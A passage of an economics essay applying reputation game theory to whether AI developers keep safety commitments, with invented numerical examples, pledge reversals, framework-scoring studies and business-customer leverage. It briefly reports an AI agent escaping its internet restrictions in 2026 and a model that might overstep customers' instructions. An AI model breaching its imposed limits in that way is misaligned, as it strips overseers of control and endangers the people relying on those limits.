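new p = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose rivals put the probability p that the chain is strong, meaning that it always fights, at 10 percent. If a weak chain would fight one time in three, a fight raises p to 25 percent. If a weak chain would certainly fight, a fight leaves p at 10 percent, because both types would have fought. If the chain ever shares a market, rivals know that it is weak, and all later rivals enter its markets.

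Let b be the rival's profit from sharing the market, 0.5 in the table. A rival stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is greater than b. Kreps and Wilson show that, with n towns left, including the present one, the rival stays out if p is greater than b multiplied by itself n times. When b is one half, the bar is 1 in 2 for the last town, 1 in 4 for the second-last, 1 in 8 for the one before, and so on. With a prior of 1 in 10, the game ends like this:

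| Towns left | Rivals' belief that the chain is strong | What the rival does | Chance that a weak chain would fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 or more** | 10% | Stays out | 100% |
| **4** | 10% | Stays out | 78% |
| **3** | 10% | Opens | 33% |
| **2** | 25%, if the chain has just fought | Opens half the time | 33% |
| **1** | 50%, if the chain has fought twice | Opens half the time | 0% |

So nobody challenges the chain until three towns remain. A weak chain then has to be unpredictable. If it always fought, rivals would learn nothing from a fight and the next one would open anyway, so the chain would have lost money on the fight for nothing. If it never fought, a single fight would convince rivals that it was strong, so it would want to fight after all. In equilibrium it fights just often enough to leave the next rival undecided about opening.

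With a prior of 1 in 1,000, rivals begin to challenge when nine towns remain, because 1 in 1,000 is below 1 in 512 and above 1 in 1,024. In a chain of 100 towns, they therefore leave the first 91 unchallenged, whereas with a prior of zero they would challenge every town. Kreps and Wilson also prove that, apart from borderline cases, this is the only way play can go unless rivals would treat a fight as a sign of weakness.

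The chain still has to be patient enough to fight. Fighting costs 1 today and can protect a profit of 2 in every later town. A weak chain gives in to its first challenger if it values the next town's profit at less than a third of today's. This is the no-breach condition again, with the cost of a fight as G and the profit from an undisturbed town as R. So doubt about motives can keep cooperation going despite a known last round, but not if the promise fails the earlier steps.

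### Doubt about the theory itself

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same effect from a weaker assumption. Their chain loses money on every fight, and its rivals believe this, but the rivals allow a slight chance that they are entirely wrong about the chain and that it fights everyone by habit. In one case, a rival earns 1 if it opens unopposed, 0 if the chain fights, and at least 0.75 if it puts its money elsewhere. A chain that always fights will then face at most four challengers if rivals initially see about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it fights by habit, nine if they see a 1 in a million chance, and fourteen if they see a 1 in a billion chance, however many towns there are.

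The chain can deter rivals even when none of them doubts its motives. In another of their examples, both rivals know that the chain would rather not fight, but the chain can't tell whether the second rival knows. It would therefore fight the first rival in the hope of deterring the second, and the first rival, foreseeing this, stays out. Likewise, a developer could behave well even if all its customers were privately sure that it cares only about profit, because it can't rule out that some of them are less cynical.

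Milgrom and Roberts name product quality as a clear case where reputations of this kind should develop. They also show that the more often a firm can use a reputation, the more that reputation is worth and the more the firm will pay to keep it. A developer uses its reputation for serving the advertised model every time a customer sends a request, but it uses its reputation for running safety tests mainly when it releases a model. By this reasoning, it has more reason to protect the first reputation.

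### From rivals to customers

In the AI version, customers decide in each round whether to trust the developer. The strong chain becomes a committed developer, which keeps its promise no matter what, and the weak chain becomes a strategic one. Keeping the promise corresponds to fighting, because it is expensive now but may bring in more business later. The same logic applies, but some of the results change.

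While its reputation keeps rivals out, the chain pays nothing to maintain it, because it has nobody to fight. But a developer has to keep its promise in every round in which customers trust it. To pass for a committed developer, a strategic one must therefore run the tests or serve the advertised model, so its customers get what they paid for.

Mistrust is also harder to escape. A rival that doubts the chain opens a shop, which gives the chain a chance to fight, but customers who doubt a developer stay away, so it can't show them that it would have kept its word. Suppose customers initially see a 1 in 10 chance that the developer is honest, and need an even chance of honest treatment before they buy. A strategic developer then always keeps its promise while five or more rounds remain. With four left, it breaks the promise about 22 percent of the time. After that, customers may refuse to buy,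 and once they do, trust doesn't return.

Finally, customers may not see a developer break a promise, whereas a town can see a price war. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy in their model, and suspect that this fragility makes it powerful. A vague promise makes a developer's reputation harder to destroy, which should weaken reputation's effect.

A kept promise makes customers think the developer is more likely to be committed only if they believe a strategic developer might have broken it. If they believe both types would have kept every promise, even years of kept promises won't change their estimate.

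### What a patient firm can secure

These games end on a known date, but real businesses usually don't. With no end date, too many outcomes are possible. In Mailath's example from earlier, a moderately patient firm can average anything from 1 per period, when customers always buy the cheap product, to 2, when it always makes an effort and they buy the expensive one. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a small suspicion that the firm is committed rules out the bad outcomes if the firm is patient enough.

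The proof is based on what a strategic firm could earn by making an effort in every period, whatever customers expect. Customers buy the cheap product only when they think effort is less likely than not. If they then see effort, their belief that the firm is committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Starting from 1 in 1,000, nine doublings take that belief past one half, after which they buy the expensive product. So customers buy the cheap product at most nine times. In the worst case, they do so in the first nine periods, and the firm earns 0 in each of those and 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, its discounted average payoff is 2 × δ⁹.

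For a firm that discounts at 1 percent a month, the guarantee is 1.83. Since the firm could always choose this course, no equilibrium can give it less. For the less patient developer in the invented example, whose δ is about 0.951, the guarantee is only 1.27, so the bound is not very informative for impatient developers. The bound also fails, however patient the firm is, if customers are sure that no committed type exists.

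Fudenberg and Levine extended the result in 1992 to cases where customers see only a noisy signal of conduct, such as the quality of a meal. In the earlier restaurant example, noise could wipe out the whole gain from honesty. But if diners think the cook may be careful by nature, a patient enough restaurant can expect an average payoff close to 2.

The signal has to contain some information, though, and customers learn nothing about safety tests from using a model. Unless customers learn what happened from test results or outside testers, a strategic developer gains no reputation by running the tests and so has no reputational reason to run them.

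### Why an imitator's reputation wears out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a strategic firm can't keep a reputation for committed behaviour for ever when customers see only noisy signals of its conduct. Customers eventually become almost certain that the firm is strategic.

If diners were convinced that even a strategic cook would always take care, they would blame every bad meal on luck, and the restaurant's reputation would not suffer. The cook would then have no reason to take care. So in any equilibrium a strategic cook must sometimes be careless, and over time diners learn from the meals that the cook is strategic.

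An invented case shows how slowly this happens. Diners are 99 percent sure that the cook is committed, and think a strategic cook would always be careless. Careful cooking yields a good meal nine times in ten, and careless cooking five times in ten. One bad meal lowers the diners' belief only to about 95 percent, so an occasional lapse does little harm to the cook's reputation. But a cook who is careless one time in ten will serve about 140 bad meals in a thousand, compared with about 100 for a committed cook, and luck rarely produces a gap that large. If diners could see into the kitchen, a single lapse would expose a strategic cook, which could give the cook reason to keep cooking carefully for ever.

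The two theorems are compatible because they describe different parts of the firm's life. Fudenberg and Levine's bound applies to the value of all future profit, calculated at the start, and a firm that discounts the future gives little weight to late profit. For the less patient developer, all profit after month 100 makes up less than 1 percent of the total, so it can be almost as well off as a committed developer even if it has lost its reputation by the ninth year. The order of the assumptions also differs. Fudenberg and Levine fix customers' initial suspicion and ask how patient the firm must be. Cripps and colleagues also fix the firm's patience, then look far enough ahead that the suspicion has shrunk below the level this patience requires.

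Future outcomes that a firm discounts can still matter a great deal to everyone else. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a social planner also cares about customers in the distant future, and that an analyst often doesn't know how old a relationship is. Both points apply to someone assessing a developer's safety promises.

Reputation can last if something keeps renewing customers' doubt. Cripps and colleagues suggest models in which the firm's type changes from time to time. A new chief executive, a new owner or the departure of a safety team could change a developer's type. The firm then has a reason to prove itself again, but customers give less weight to the record it built under the old management.

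Customers can also learn about motives from news unrelated to how the company treated them, such as internal messages that come out in a lawsuit. Mailath and Samuelson analyze a case where such news arrives every period. If the news identifies the firm's type correctly more than about 78 percent of the time, the guaranteed profit from imitation disappears. If it is only slightly more accurate than a guess, nearly all of that profit is still guaranteed.

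### Customers who copy one another

All these results assume that customers can look up the firm's past behavior. But many people choose an AI product because others use it, and know little about how the developer has behaved. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studies buyers who see every earlier buyer's choice but only a limited number of the seller's past actions. Buyers can then continue to mistrust the seller, no matter how patient it is.

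In Pei's example, good service to a buyer who doesn't trust the seller costs the seller 1, and mutual trust is worth 2 a period. Buyers mostly stay away at first. If the last buyer got good service, there is a small chance that the next one will trust the seller, and once one does, trust spreads and lasts. A patient seller will provide good service even when that chance is tiny. At a discount factor of 0.99, lasting trust is worth about 200, so a chance of roughly 0.5 percent justifies the cost of 1. Buyers' choices then reveal very little about the seller, and winning the first trusting buyer takes about 200 periods of good service on average. A more patient seller would accept an even smaller chance and wait longer.

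Letting buyers see a few more of the seller's past acts doesn't rule out this outcome. Pei finds that a regulator can rule it out by inspecting a small fraction of products and certifying the good ones, provided nobody can forge the certificate or attach it to a bad product. Announcing only which inspected products are bad doesn't work.

Pei had markets in developing countries in mind, such as those for malaria drugs and milk powder. AI customers have more information, since complaints and test results stay online, and the largest developers already have customers who trust them. The trap is more dangerous for newcomers and for developers trying to recover from a breach. The trap is also a reason to doubt that published incident reports alone could build trust in safety testing, because they record only failures. A certificate from an outside tester could build that trust if developers could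 get one only by running the tests.

### Which committed type customers have in mind

Kreps and Wilson themselves raise the most serious objection to these models. They suspect that a theorist can make a long game produce almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and they say that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. Customers and rivals watch the same developer but may have different doubts about it. If customers suspect that it may be committed to honesty, a strategic developer imitates honesty. If rivals suspect that it may be committed to winning the AI race whatever the consequences, a strategic developer may gain by imitating that instead.

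A reputation is also specific to a kind of conduct. A developer that always serves the advertised model may persuade customers that it is the kind of company that does so. Whether they also expect it to delay a profitable release to finish its tests depends on how they think the two traits are related, and its record of serving the advertised model can't show them that.

Milgrom and Roberts give a reason to take committed types seriously. A firm consists of many people with their own aims, so it may not act to maximise a single goal. Engineers who would refuse to fake a test, or would report the faking, can make a profit-minded company behave like a committed one. A developer that has imitated commitment for years may have hired many such people. This is only a possibility, and it becomes less likely if they leave.

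### When the stakes rise

Customers of an AI company benefit when a strategic developer imitates a committed one. To pass as committed, the developer runs real tests and serves the real model, possibly for many years, and outsiders can use that time to improve their methods of checking. In Kreps and Wilson's game, the good conduct fails in the last few rounds. AI may not have a last round, but imitation can also fail without one if the gain from a breach keeps growing. That seems likely for safety tests, because a more capable model may be worth more to release early. A more capable model may also do more harm if it is unsafe.

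Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases four models, a year apart. Customers think there is a 60 percent chance that it is committed to running its safety tests. If it skips the tests, customers always find out within a month and never come back, which costs the less patient developer $1.94 billion in future rent.

| Release | Gain from skipping the tests | What a strategic developer does | Customers' belief, before the release, that it is committed |
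|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $3 million | Runs the tests | 60% |
| **2** | $30 million | Runs the tests | 60% |
| **3** | $300 million | Runs the tests | 60% |
| **4** | $3 billion | Skips the tests | 60% |

Both types behave identically on the first three releases, so customers learn nothing from them about which type the developer is. The chance that it keeps its promise on the fourth is 60 percent, the same as before it had any record. Someone who judged by the record alone would estimate a higher chance. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of another success, gives 80 percent after three successes out of three. If the developer kept thirty more promises that were as easy to keep as the first three, the rule would give 97 percent, but the true chance would still be 60 percent.

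The prospect of the fourth release makes a strategic developer behave better on the third. If it skipped the tests on the third, it would lose its rent. It would also lose the chance to gain $3 billion by skipping them on the fourth a year later, because few customers would buy that model.

Early conduct can still expose some strategic developers. Suppose half of them are so short of cash that their reputation is worth only $200 million to them, and they are too impatient to wait a year for the $3 billion. These impatient developers skip the tests on the third release, and customers find out. If a developer runs those tests, customers can rule out the impatient kind, and their belief that it is committed rises from 60 to 75 percent. The remaining 25 percent is the chance that it is strategic and patient, in which case it skips the tests on the fourth release.

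## Judge which acts an imitator would not copy

As in the four-release example, an act is evidence of commitment only if a strategic developer would be less likely than a committed one to perform it. Economists call such acts costly signals. An act separates the two types completely only if a strategic developer would lose more by performing it than it would gain by being believed.

In the starting example, with its invented numbers, trust is worth up to $10 billion. If all of that trust depended on one gesture, an imitator would copy the gesture as long as it cost less than the trust was worth. Usually a single gesture affects much less of the trust. Delaying a new model by two weeks costs the developer in the example about $150 million. The less patient version of the developer, whose trust is worth at most $1.94 billion, would copy the delay if it protected at least 8 percent of that trust.

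More expensive gestures don't easily solve the problem. Trust is worth at least as much money to a strategic developer as to a committed one, because the strategic developer can collect the same rent and later profit from a breach. So any gesture that is profitable for a committed developer is also profitable for an imitator. Spending alone can prove commitment only if the developer spends more than the trust will ever earn back.

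An act is better evidence of honesty if it costs a dishonest developer more than an honest one. Suppose a developer lets outside evaluators watch its safety tests, at a cost of $20 million in staff time. A developer that planned to skip the tests would also lose the $300 million it hoped to gain by skipping them, so letting the evaluators in would cost it $320 million. If the extra trust is worth $100 million, only the honest developer lets them in. If the trust is worth $500 million, both do, but the dishonest developer then has to run the tests, so customers get what it promised.

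### Showing that a firm is not careless

Firms may also want to prove only that they are not incompetent. In a model that Mailath and Samuelson describe, some firms are "inept" and can only make a low effort, while normal firms choose how hard to work. A normal firm works hard so that customers won't mistake it for an inept one. The title of an early paper on the model, *Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be*, sums up the idea.

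In the restaurant example, one bad meal did little harm to a cook whom diners almost fully trusted. If they had thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the cook was careful, the same meal would have lowered that estimate to 17 percent. So a firm with an excellent reputation has less reason to keep making an effort than one with an average reputation. Continuing doubt among customers can therefore be good for a firm. Mailath and Samuelson find that effort can last if there is always some chance that an inept owner has taken over, provided the effort doesn't cost the firm too much.

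In AI, the counterpart of the inept firm is a developer that lacks the staff or the will to run serious tests. Acts that cost little money can't prove commitment, but a developer that omits them may reveal that it is careless. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework, which explains how a developer will judge and handle severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so. Their failure is harder to excuse because publishing a framework costs almost nothing compared with training a model, though for the same reason the other twelve proved little by publishing theirs.

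A firm can also do harm by trying not to look like a bad one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, uses a mechanic to explain a model by Ely and Välimäki, which Mailath and Samuelson also retell. Some cars need a tune-up and others a new engine, and drivers can't tell which. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good mechanic who happens to get many cars with ruined engines starts to look like a bad one, and one more replacement will lose him all future business.

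Suppose both sides gain 1 from the right repair and lose 2 from the wrong one. The good mechanic then gains by doing a useless tune-up if the discount factor is above 0.75, because losing 2 today preserves a profit of 1 on every later visit. Drivers foresee this and stop hiring the mechanic after one fewer engine replacement. The same reasoning then applies to the new, lower limit, and so on until nobody hires the mechanic at all. Wolitzky adds that the problem disappears if drivers think a mechanic who always makes the right repair is much more likely than a bad one.

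Publishing AI incidents can make a careful developer look careless, because it searches harder for problems and so finds more of them. If customers counted incident reports against a developer without asking how hard its rivals had searched, a careful developer close to losing its customers would have a reason to stop publishing.

Wolitzky also points out that the contrast between avoiding a bad type and imitating a good one no longer holds when there are more than two types. An AI company's customers probably think it could be careless, strategic or committed. An act that rules out carelessness still leaves them unsure whether the company is strategic or committed.

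### Four questions about any act

An assessor can ask the same questions about every pause, pledge or refusal:

1. What did it cost the developer, compared with the trust it protected?
2. Can the developer reverse it?
3. Did an outsider verify it?
4. Did it also serve the developer's commercial interest? If so, a strategic developer might have done it anyway.

OpenAI announced in July 2023 that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said the research was needed because existing methods would not work on such systems. Both leaders of the research team left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into its other teams. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The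 announcement had cost OpenAI nothing, and outsiders could not see how it divided up its chips.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

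The companies that paused work in 2026 gave something up immediately. Besides the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Anthropic later put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January.

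ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited a delay to one of the company's Muse models over safety and security concerns. He cited it while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

| Act | Cost | Reversible | Outside check | Commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge** | None until it handed over the chips | Yes | None possible from public information | Helped to attract researchers |
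| **Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge** | None until a pause fell due | Yes, and Anthropic reversed it | Outsiders could read the text but not see internal models | Reassured customers and regulators |
| **OpenAI's 2026 pauses and shelved model** | Weeks of training and a planned release | Yes | Anyone can see a missing release, but not a training pause | Avoided selling a model that might overstep customers' instructions |
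| **Anthropic's 2026 pauses** | Weeks of training, and a later start on the next model | Yes | Mainly the company's own account | Could free scarce chips for paying customers |
| **Meta's delayed release** | Sales during the delay | Yes | Mainly the company's own account | Supported its case against an industry slowdown |

Judged by these questions, none of the five acts would distinguish a committed developer from a patient imitator. The pauses are better evidence than the pledges, because the developers gave something up by pausing. But each pause came when regulators, customers or investors were watching closely, and the developer could end it at any time.

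The promise to embed outside evaluators could become the most informative act. Anthropic made that commitment on its own in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An announcement costs both types of developer the same, but giving evaluators access to logs and staff costs a cheat far more, as in the $320 million example. In the earlier invented calculation, where a discovered breach costs 30 percent of the rent, the less patient developer skips its tests unless the chance of discovery is above 52 percent. Evaluators who could publish without the company's permission might raise the chance that far, and customers would then have less need to know which type they were dealing with. But a strategic developer could copy the act cheaply if it chose the evaluators, approved their reports and could dismiss them.

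### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 yes-or-no questions based on eight promises that companies made from 2023 onwards. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Meta and Amazon 67, and Apple 13.

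A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even though only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. So a company could score low because it broke its promises or because it kept them without publishing the evidence. Companies with no audio or image models automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, which helps explain the average score of 92 percent on that promise.

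Scores on individual questions are better evidence of motives than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which their sales staff would want to publicise anyway. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives 22.9 percent, which doesn't fit its company scores. Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell, but the study can't show what they would have done without the promises.

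A high safety ranking is poor evidence of commitment, because a developer can rank above all its rivals while weakening its own promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C+. Anthropic ranked first with that grade, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the evaluators also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their promises, as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports.

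*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured the weakening by comparing successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Among the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, slightly under half of all the changes were weakenings.

Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own announcement or list of changes. Developers did not mention about 30 percent of changes, and for another 34 percent they named the general subject but not what had changed. These two groups included 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research had given a twofold increase over 2020–2024 rates as an example. The new text referred only to "historical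 rates", and the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Claude models did the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the documents independently. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, though the main patterns held when the model was changed. Zhu infers nothing about intent, since the people who write announcements may simply be proudest of what they have added.

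### When a developer drops a pledge

A developer that announces the end of a pledge before acting against it has not breached it in the sense used here, because customers can see the change. But if the developer can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive, the promise offers little protection. A developer may drop a pledge because it is strategic, because circumstances have changed, or because the pledge was badly drafted. These explanations should produce different evidence.

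| Explanation | What an assessor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| **The developer is strategic** | It drops the pledge shortly before it would have become expensive, asks less of itself afterwards, and says little about what it removed |
| **Circumstances changed** | A specific event after the pledge explains the decision, and the developer restores the pledge if that event is reversed |
| **The pledge was badly drafted** | Staff or testers had already complained about the wording, and the new version serves the same purpose at a similar cost |

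The evidence on Anthropic's pause pledge is mixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites its removal as a change that the developer explained. It contrasts this with xAI, which replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with wording that used "may" and did not clearly justify the change. Anthropic also openly announced the most embarrassing change, which a company trying to hide a retreat would not have done.

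Other evidence favours the strategic explanation. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen that pausing alone would be costly. Zhu counted 56 commitments that version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated, 4 that it strengthened and 26 that it added. Anthropic had published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest. It also did not mention in its account that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

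A committed developer, by definition, keeps its promise however much it loses by doing so, so Anthropic was not committed to the unconditional pause. It could still be committed to the purpose behind the pledge. A company that cared about preventing a disaster might drop a pledge it had come to think useless, but the two-type model doesn't include such a company. Anthropic's later decision to delay training slightly supports the idea that it is committed to that purpose, since the old pledge no longer bound it. We can test this idea by watching what Anthropic does when pausing would let a rival overtake it.

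OpenAI's computing pledge seems badly drafted, because it set no yearly schedule. A team might expect its share immediately, while managers planned to deliver it later. But the reported refusals of the team's requests, if accurate, suggest that the company also put other uses first. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. They may have done so for commercial reasons, since defence departments are large customers, or because they sincerely changed their minds about national defence.

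Because several explanations fit the same event, a dropped pledge should lower an assessor's trust without destroying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor gives a developer a 60 percent chance of being committed to safety. A strategic developer would drop such a pledge six times in ten, and a committed one three times in ten, because circumstances changed or the wording was poor. Bayes' rule then lowers the estimate to 43 percent. Timestamped internal messages could move it much further in either direction. If they showed that managers rewrote the pledge because a particular model was about to trigger it, the strategic explanation would become far more likely. Messages in which staff asked for clearer wording long before any model came close would make bad drafting more likely.

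Who now runs the company matters too. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market in which new owners can buy the reputations of firms that leave. Competent buyers mostly choose average reputations and try to improve them, while inept buyers gain more by buying either a poor reputation or an excellent one that they can run down. New managers can similarly inherit a developer's reputation and run it down.

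## Treat large business customers separately

The estimates so far assume that every customer has the same small chance of noticing a breach and that only some of them leave. A large company buying AI for its own staff or products needs its own values of q, the chance of discovery, and s, the share lost. It buys every day, and it spends enough to justify paying engineers to repeat the same test questions each week, which a $20 subscriber would not do. When it leaves, the developer can see which account left and ask why, whereas a few thousand cancelled subscriptions look like ordinary turnover.

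### Promises between companies

In economics, a relational contract is an understanding between two firms that holds because both value continued dealing, not because a court would enforce it. Such understandings are common. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He found that companies rarely sued or threatened to sue each other, because they wanted to keep trading. One packaging manufacturer checked four years of its own orders and found that 60 to 75 percent had gone ahead without agreed terms or a binding contract.

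*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows how much such an understanding can support. A promise that depends on goodwill can be worth no more than the present value of what the two firms will together earn from dealing with each other, above what they would earn apart. If it were worth more, one firm would do better to break it and accept the end of the relationship.

This is close to the no-breach condition, except that the reputation rent R counts only the developer's profit, while Levin's total also includes the customer's gain. That gain matters if the customer can promise something too, such as an extra payment after good service. A developer that cheats then risks losing the payment as well as the future business.

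Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), added that ownership changes the temptation to break a promise. An independent supplier owns what it makes, so it is tempted to abandon its regular customer when outsiders suddenly offer more. An in-house division can't do that, but its parent company can take the work and refuse the promised bonus. Frontier developers control scarce computing capacity, so they are in the independent supplier's position.

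### When leaving is the wrong punishment

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can punish a seller only by no longer buying. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, concludes that relying on this threat alone is generally not the best relational contract available, and that paying for performance or improving the law can often do more.

A customer that leaves whenever it suspects cheating will sometimes leave an honest supplier, which weakens the threat of leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer provides a developer with $2 million a month in rent and the developer discounts at 1 percent a month. If the customer notices cheating 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the threat of leaving can deter cheating that would gain the developer up to $180 million. But if one honest month in twenty also looks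 like cheating, the customer will probably leave within a couple of years even if the developer never cheats. The developer then has less to lose by cheating, and the limit drops to about $28 million.

A price cut after a bad month avoids this, because the relationship survives an honest mistake. If cheating would gain the developer $1 million that month, a cut of about $1.2 million is enough to deter it.

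*Discretionary Latitude and the Nature of Relational Contracting* (Wu and Roe, 2007, preliminary draft) reports an experiment in which 216 people made 1,313 trades in an artificial market. Traders captured the largest share of the possible gains when an outside party enforced both price and quality. They did next best when nothing was enforceable and buyers could pay whatever they liked after seeing the quality, and worst when the price was fixed and buyers could only refuse to trade again. Buyers who were free to change the price cut it in 58 percent of trades and raised it in 12 percent. The participants were trading for small sums in a laboratory, but the result is a reason to ask whether an AI developer's customers can demand money back as well as leave.

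Courts can also help hold developers to their promises. MacLeod points out that a buyer won't sue over a $100 defect but may well sue over a $10,000 one. Legal enforcement therefore suits large contracts better than subscriptions, though the buyer still has to prove the breach.

A contract can reduce that problem by setting a refund in advance. MacLeod distinguishes goods that usually work from goods that usually fail, such as research projects. If claiming a payment is costly, it makes sense to tie the payment to the rarer outcome. Suppose each claim costs $20,000 and a service has one bad month in fifty. Refunds for bad months would cost an average of $400 a month to claim, while bonuses for good months would cost $19,600. Refunds therefore suit ordinary access to a model, while a bonus suits an AI agent hired to attempt a hard discovery.

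The wording also changes what counts as a broken promise. If a developer promises a service that never fails, every failure damages its reputation, whereas if it promises a refund for each failure, only a refusal to pay does. Promising refunds protects honest developers from blame for bad luck, but it also lets a developer provide poor service whenever refunds are cheaper than good service.

### What one large customer can enforce

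The $180 million is the right-hand side of the no-breach condition with q = 0.9 and s = 1, calculated as 0.9 × 1 × $2 million divided by 0.01. For the less patient developer, whose effective discount rate is 5.15 percent, it is $35 million.

Whether the threat of losing one customer is enough to keep a developer to its promise depends on the promise. Substituting a weaker model for one customer saves money only on that customer's requests, so the gain, like the loss, is small. A customer ten times larger has ten times as much business to withdraw, but the developer also saves ten times as much by cheating it, so size alone gives the customer no advantage. Large customers have more influence because they are more likely to notice the cheating and to leave.

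Skipping safety tests is different because the developer skips them for everyone at once, gaining $300 million in the invented example. One such customer can't deter that. Two could deter the patient developer, but it would take nine to deter the less patient one.

Suppose a developer's five largest customers provide a quarter of its $100 million monthly rent. All five leave if they discover a breach, whereas the rent from the other customers falls by 30 percent.

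| Invented example, less patient developer | Five largest customers | Everyone else | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large customers can inspect the tests (q = 0.9, against 0.1 for the rest)** | $436 million | $44 million | $480 million |
| **Large customers know no more than the rest (q = 0.1 for all)** | $49 million | $44 million | $92 million |

In the first case the developer runs its tests, and in the second it skips them. The right to inspect the test results matters far more here than the size of the customers. The assumption that the five customers provide a quarter of the rent is also generous, because large buyers negotiate discounts. If they provided only a tenth, the total in the first case would be about $227 million, and skipping the tests would be profitable again.

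Small customers share this protection only when the developer must treat all customers alike. A developer can't run a safety test for one buyer and skip it for another, but it can send the real model to a company that checks and a weaker one to customers who don't. An assessor should not use large customers' q to judge what subscribers receive.

### What the filings show

Large businesses provide much of Anthropic's income. Kahn puts revenue from business customers who pay by usage at about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80 percent of the total. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the past year, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million.

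Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10 percent. That is an average of about $185 million a month each. Anthropic depends less on its very largest customers than it did in 2025, when two customers it doesn't name each provided 12 percent of revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). OpenAI, with about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, probably relies less on a few large buyers.

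Many of these customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the second quarter. But Kahn also reports that Anthropic is offering customers lower prices if they sign multi-year deals that have a minimum spend and can't be cancelled.

Such a deal delays the punishment. If the customer in the example had two years left on a contract that covered all its spending, the promises it could enforce by leaving would fall from $180 million to about $142 million for the patient developer, and from $35 million to about $10 million for the less patient one. A customer that accepts a minimum spend needs the right to end the contract if the developer breaks its promises.

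The service guarantees on offer mostly cover uptime. In 2025, OpenAI sold a service tier that guaranteed 99.9 percent uptime, and Anthropic had one that aimed for 99.5 percent. These terms cover a failure that customers can easily detect, so they add little protection against a secret change of model.

Customers in some regulated industries have stronger rights to inspect their suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include rights of access, inspection and audit when the supplier supports a critical function. Auditors with those rights could examine logs that outside researchers never see. The rights are meant to keep the bank or insurer running, so they may not cover a developer's tests for other dangers.

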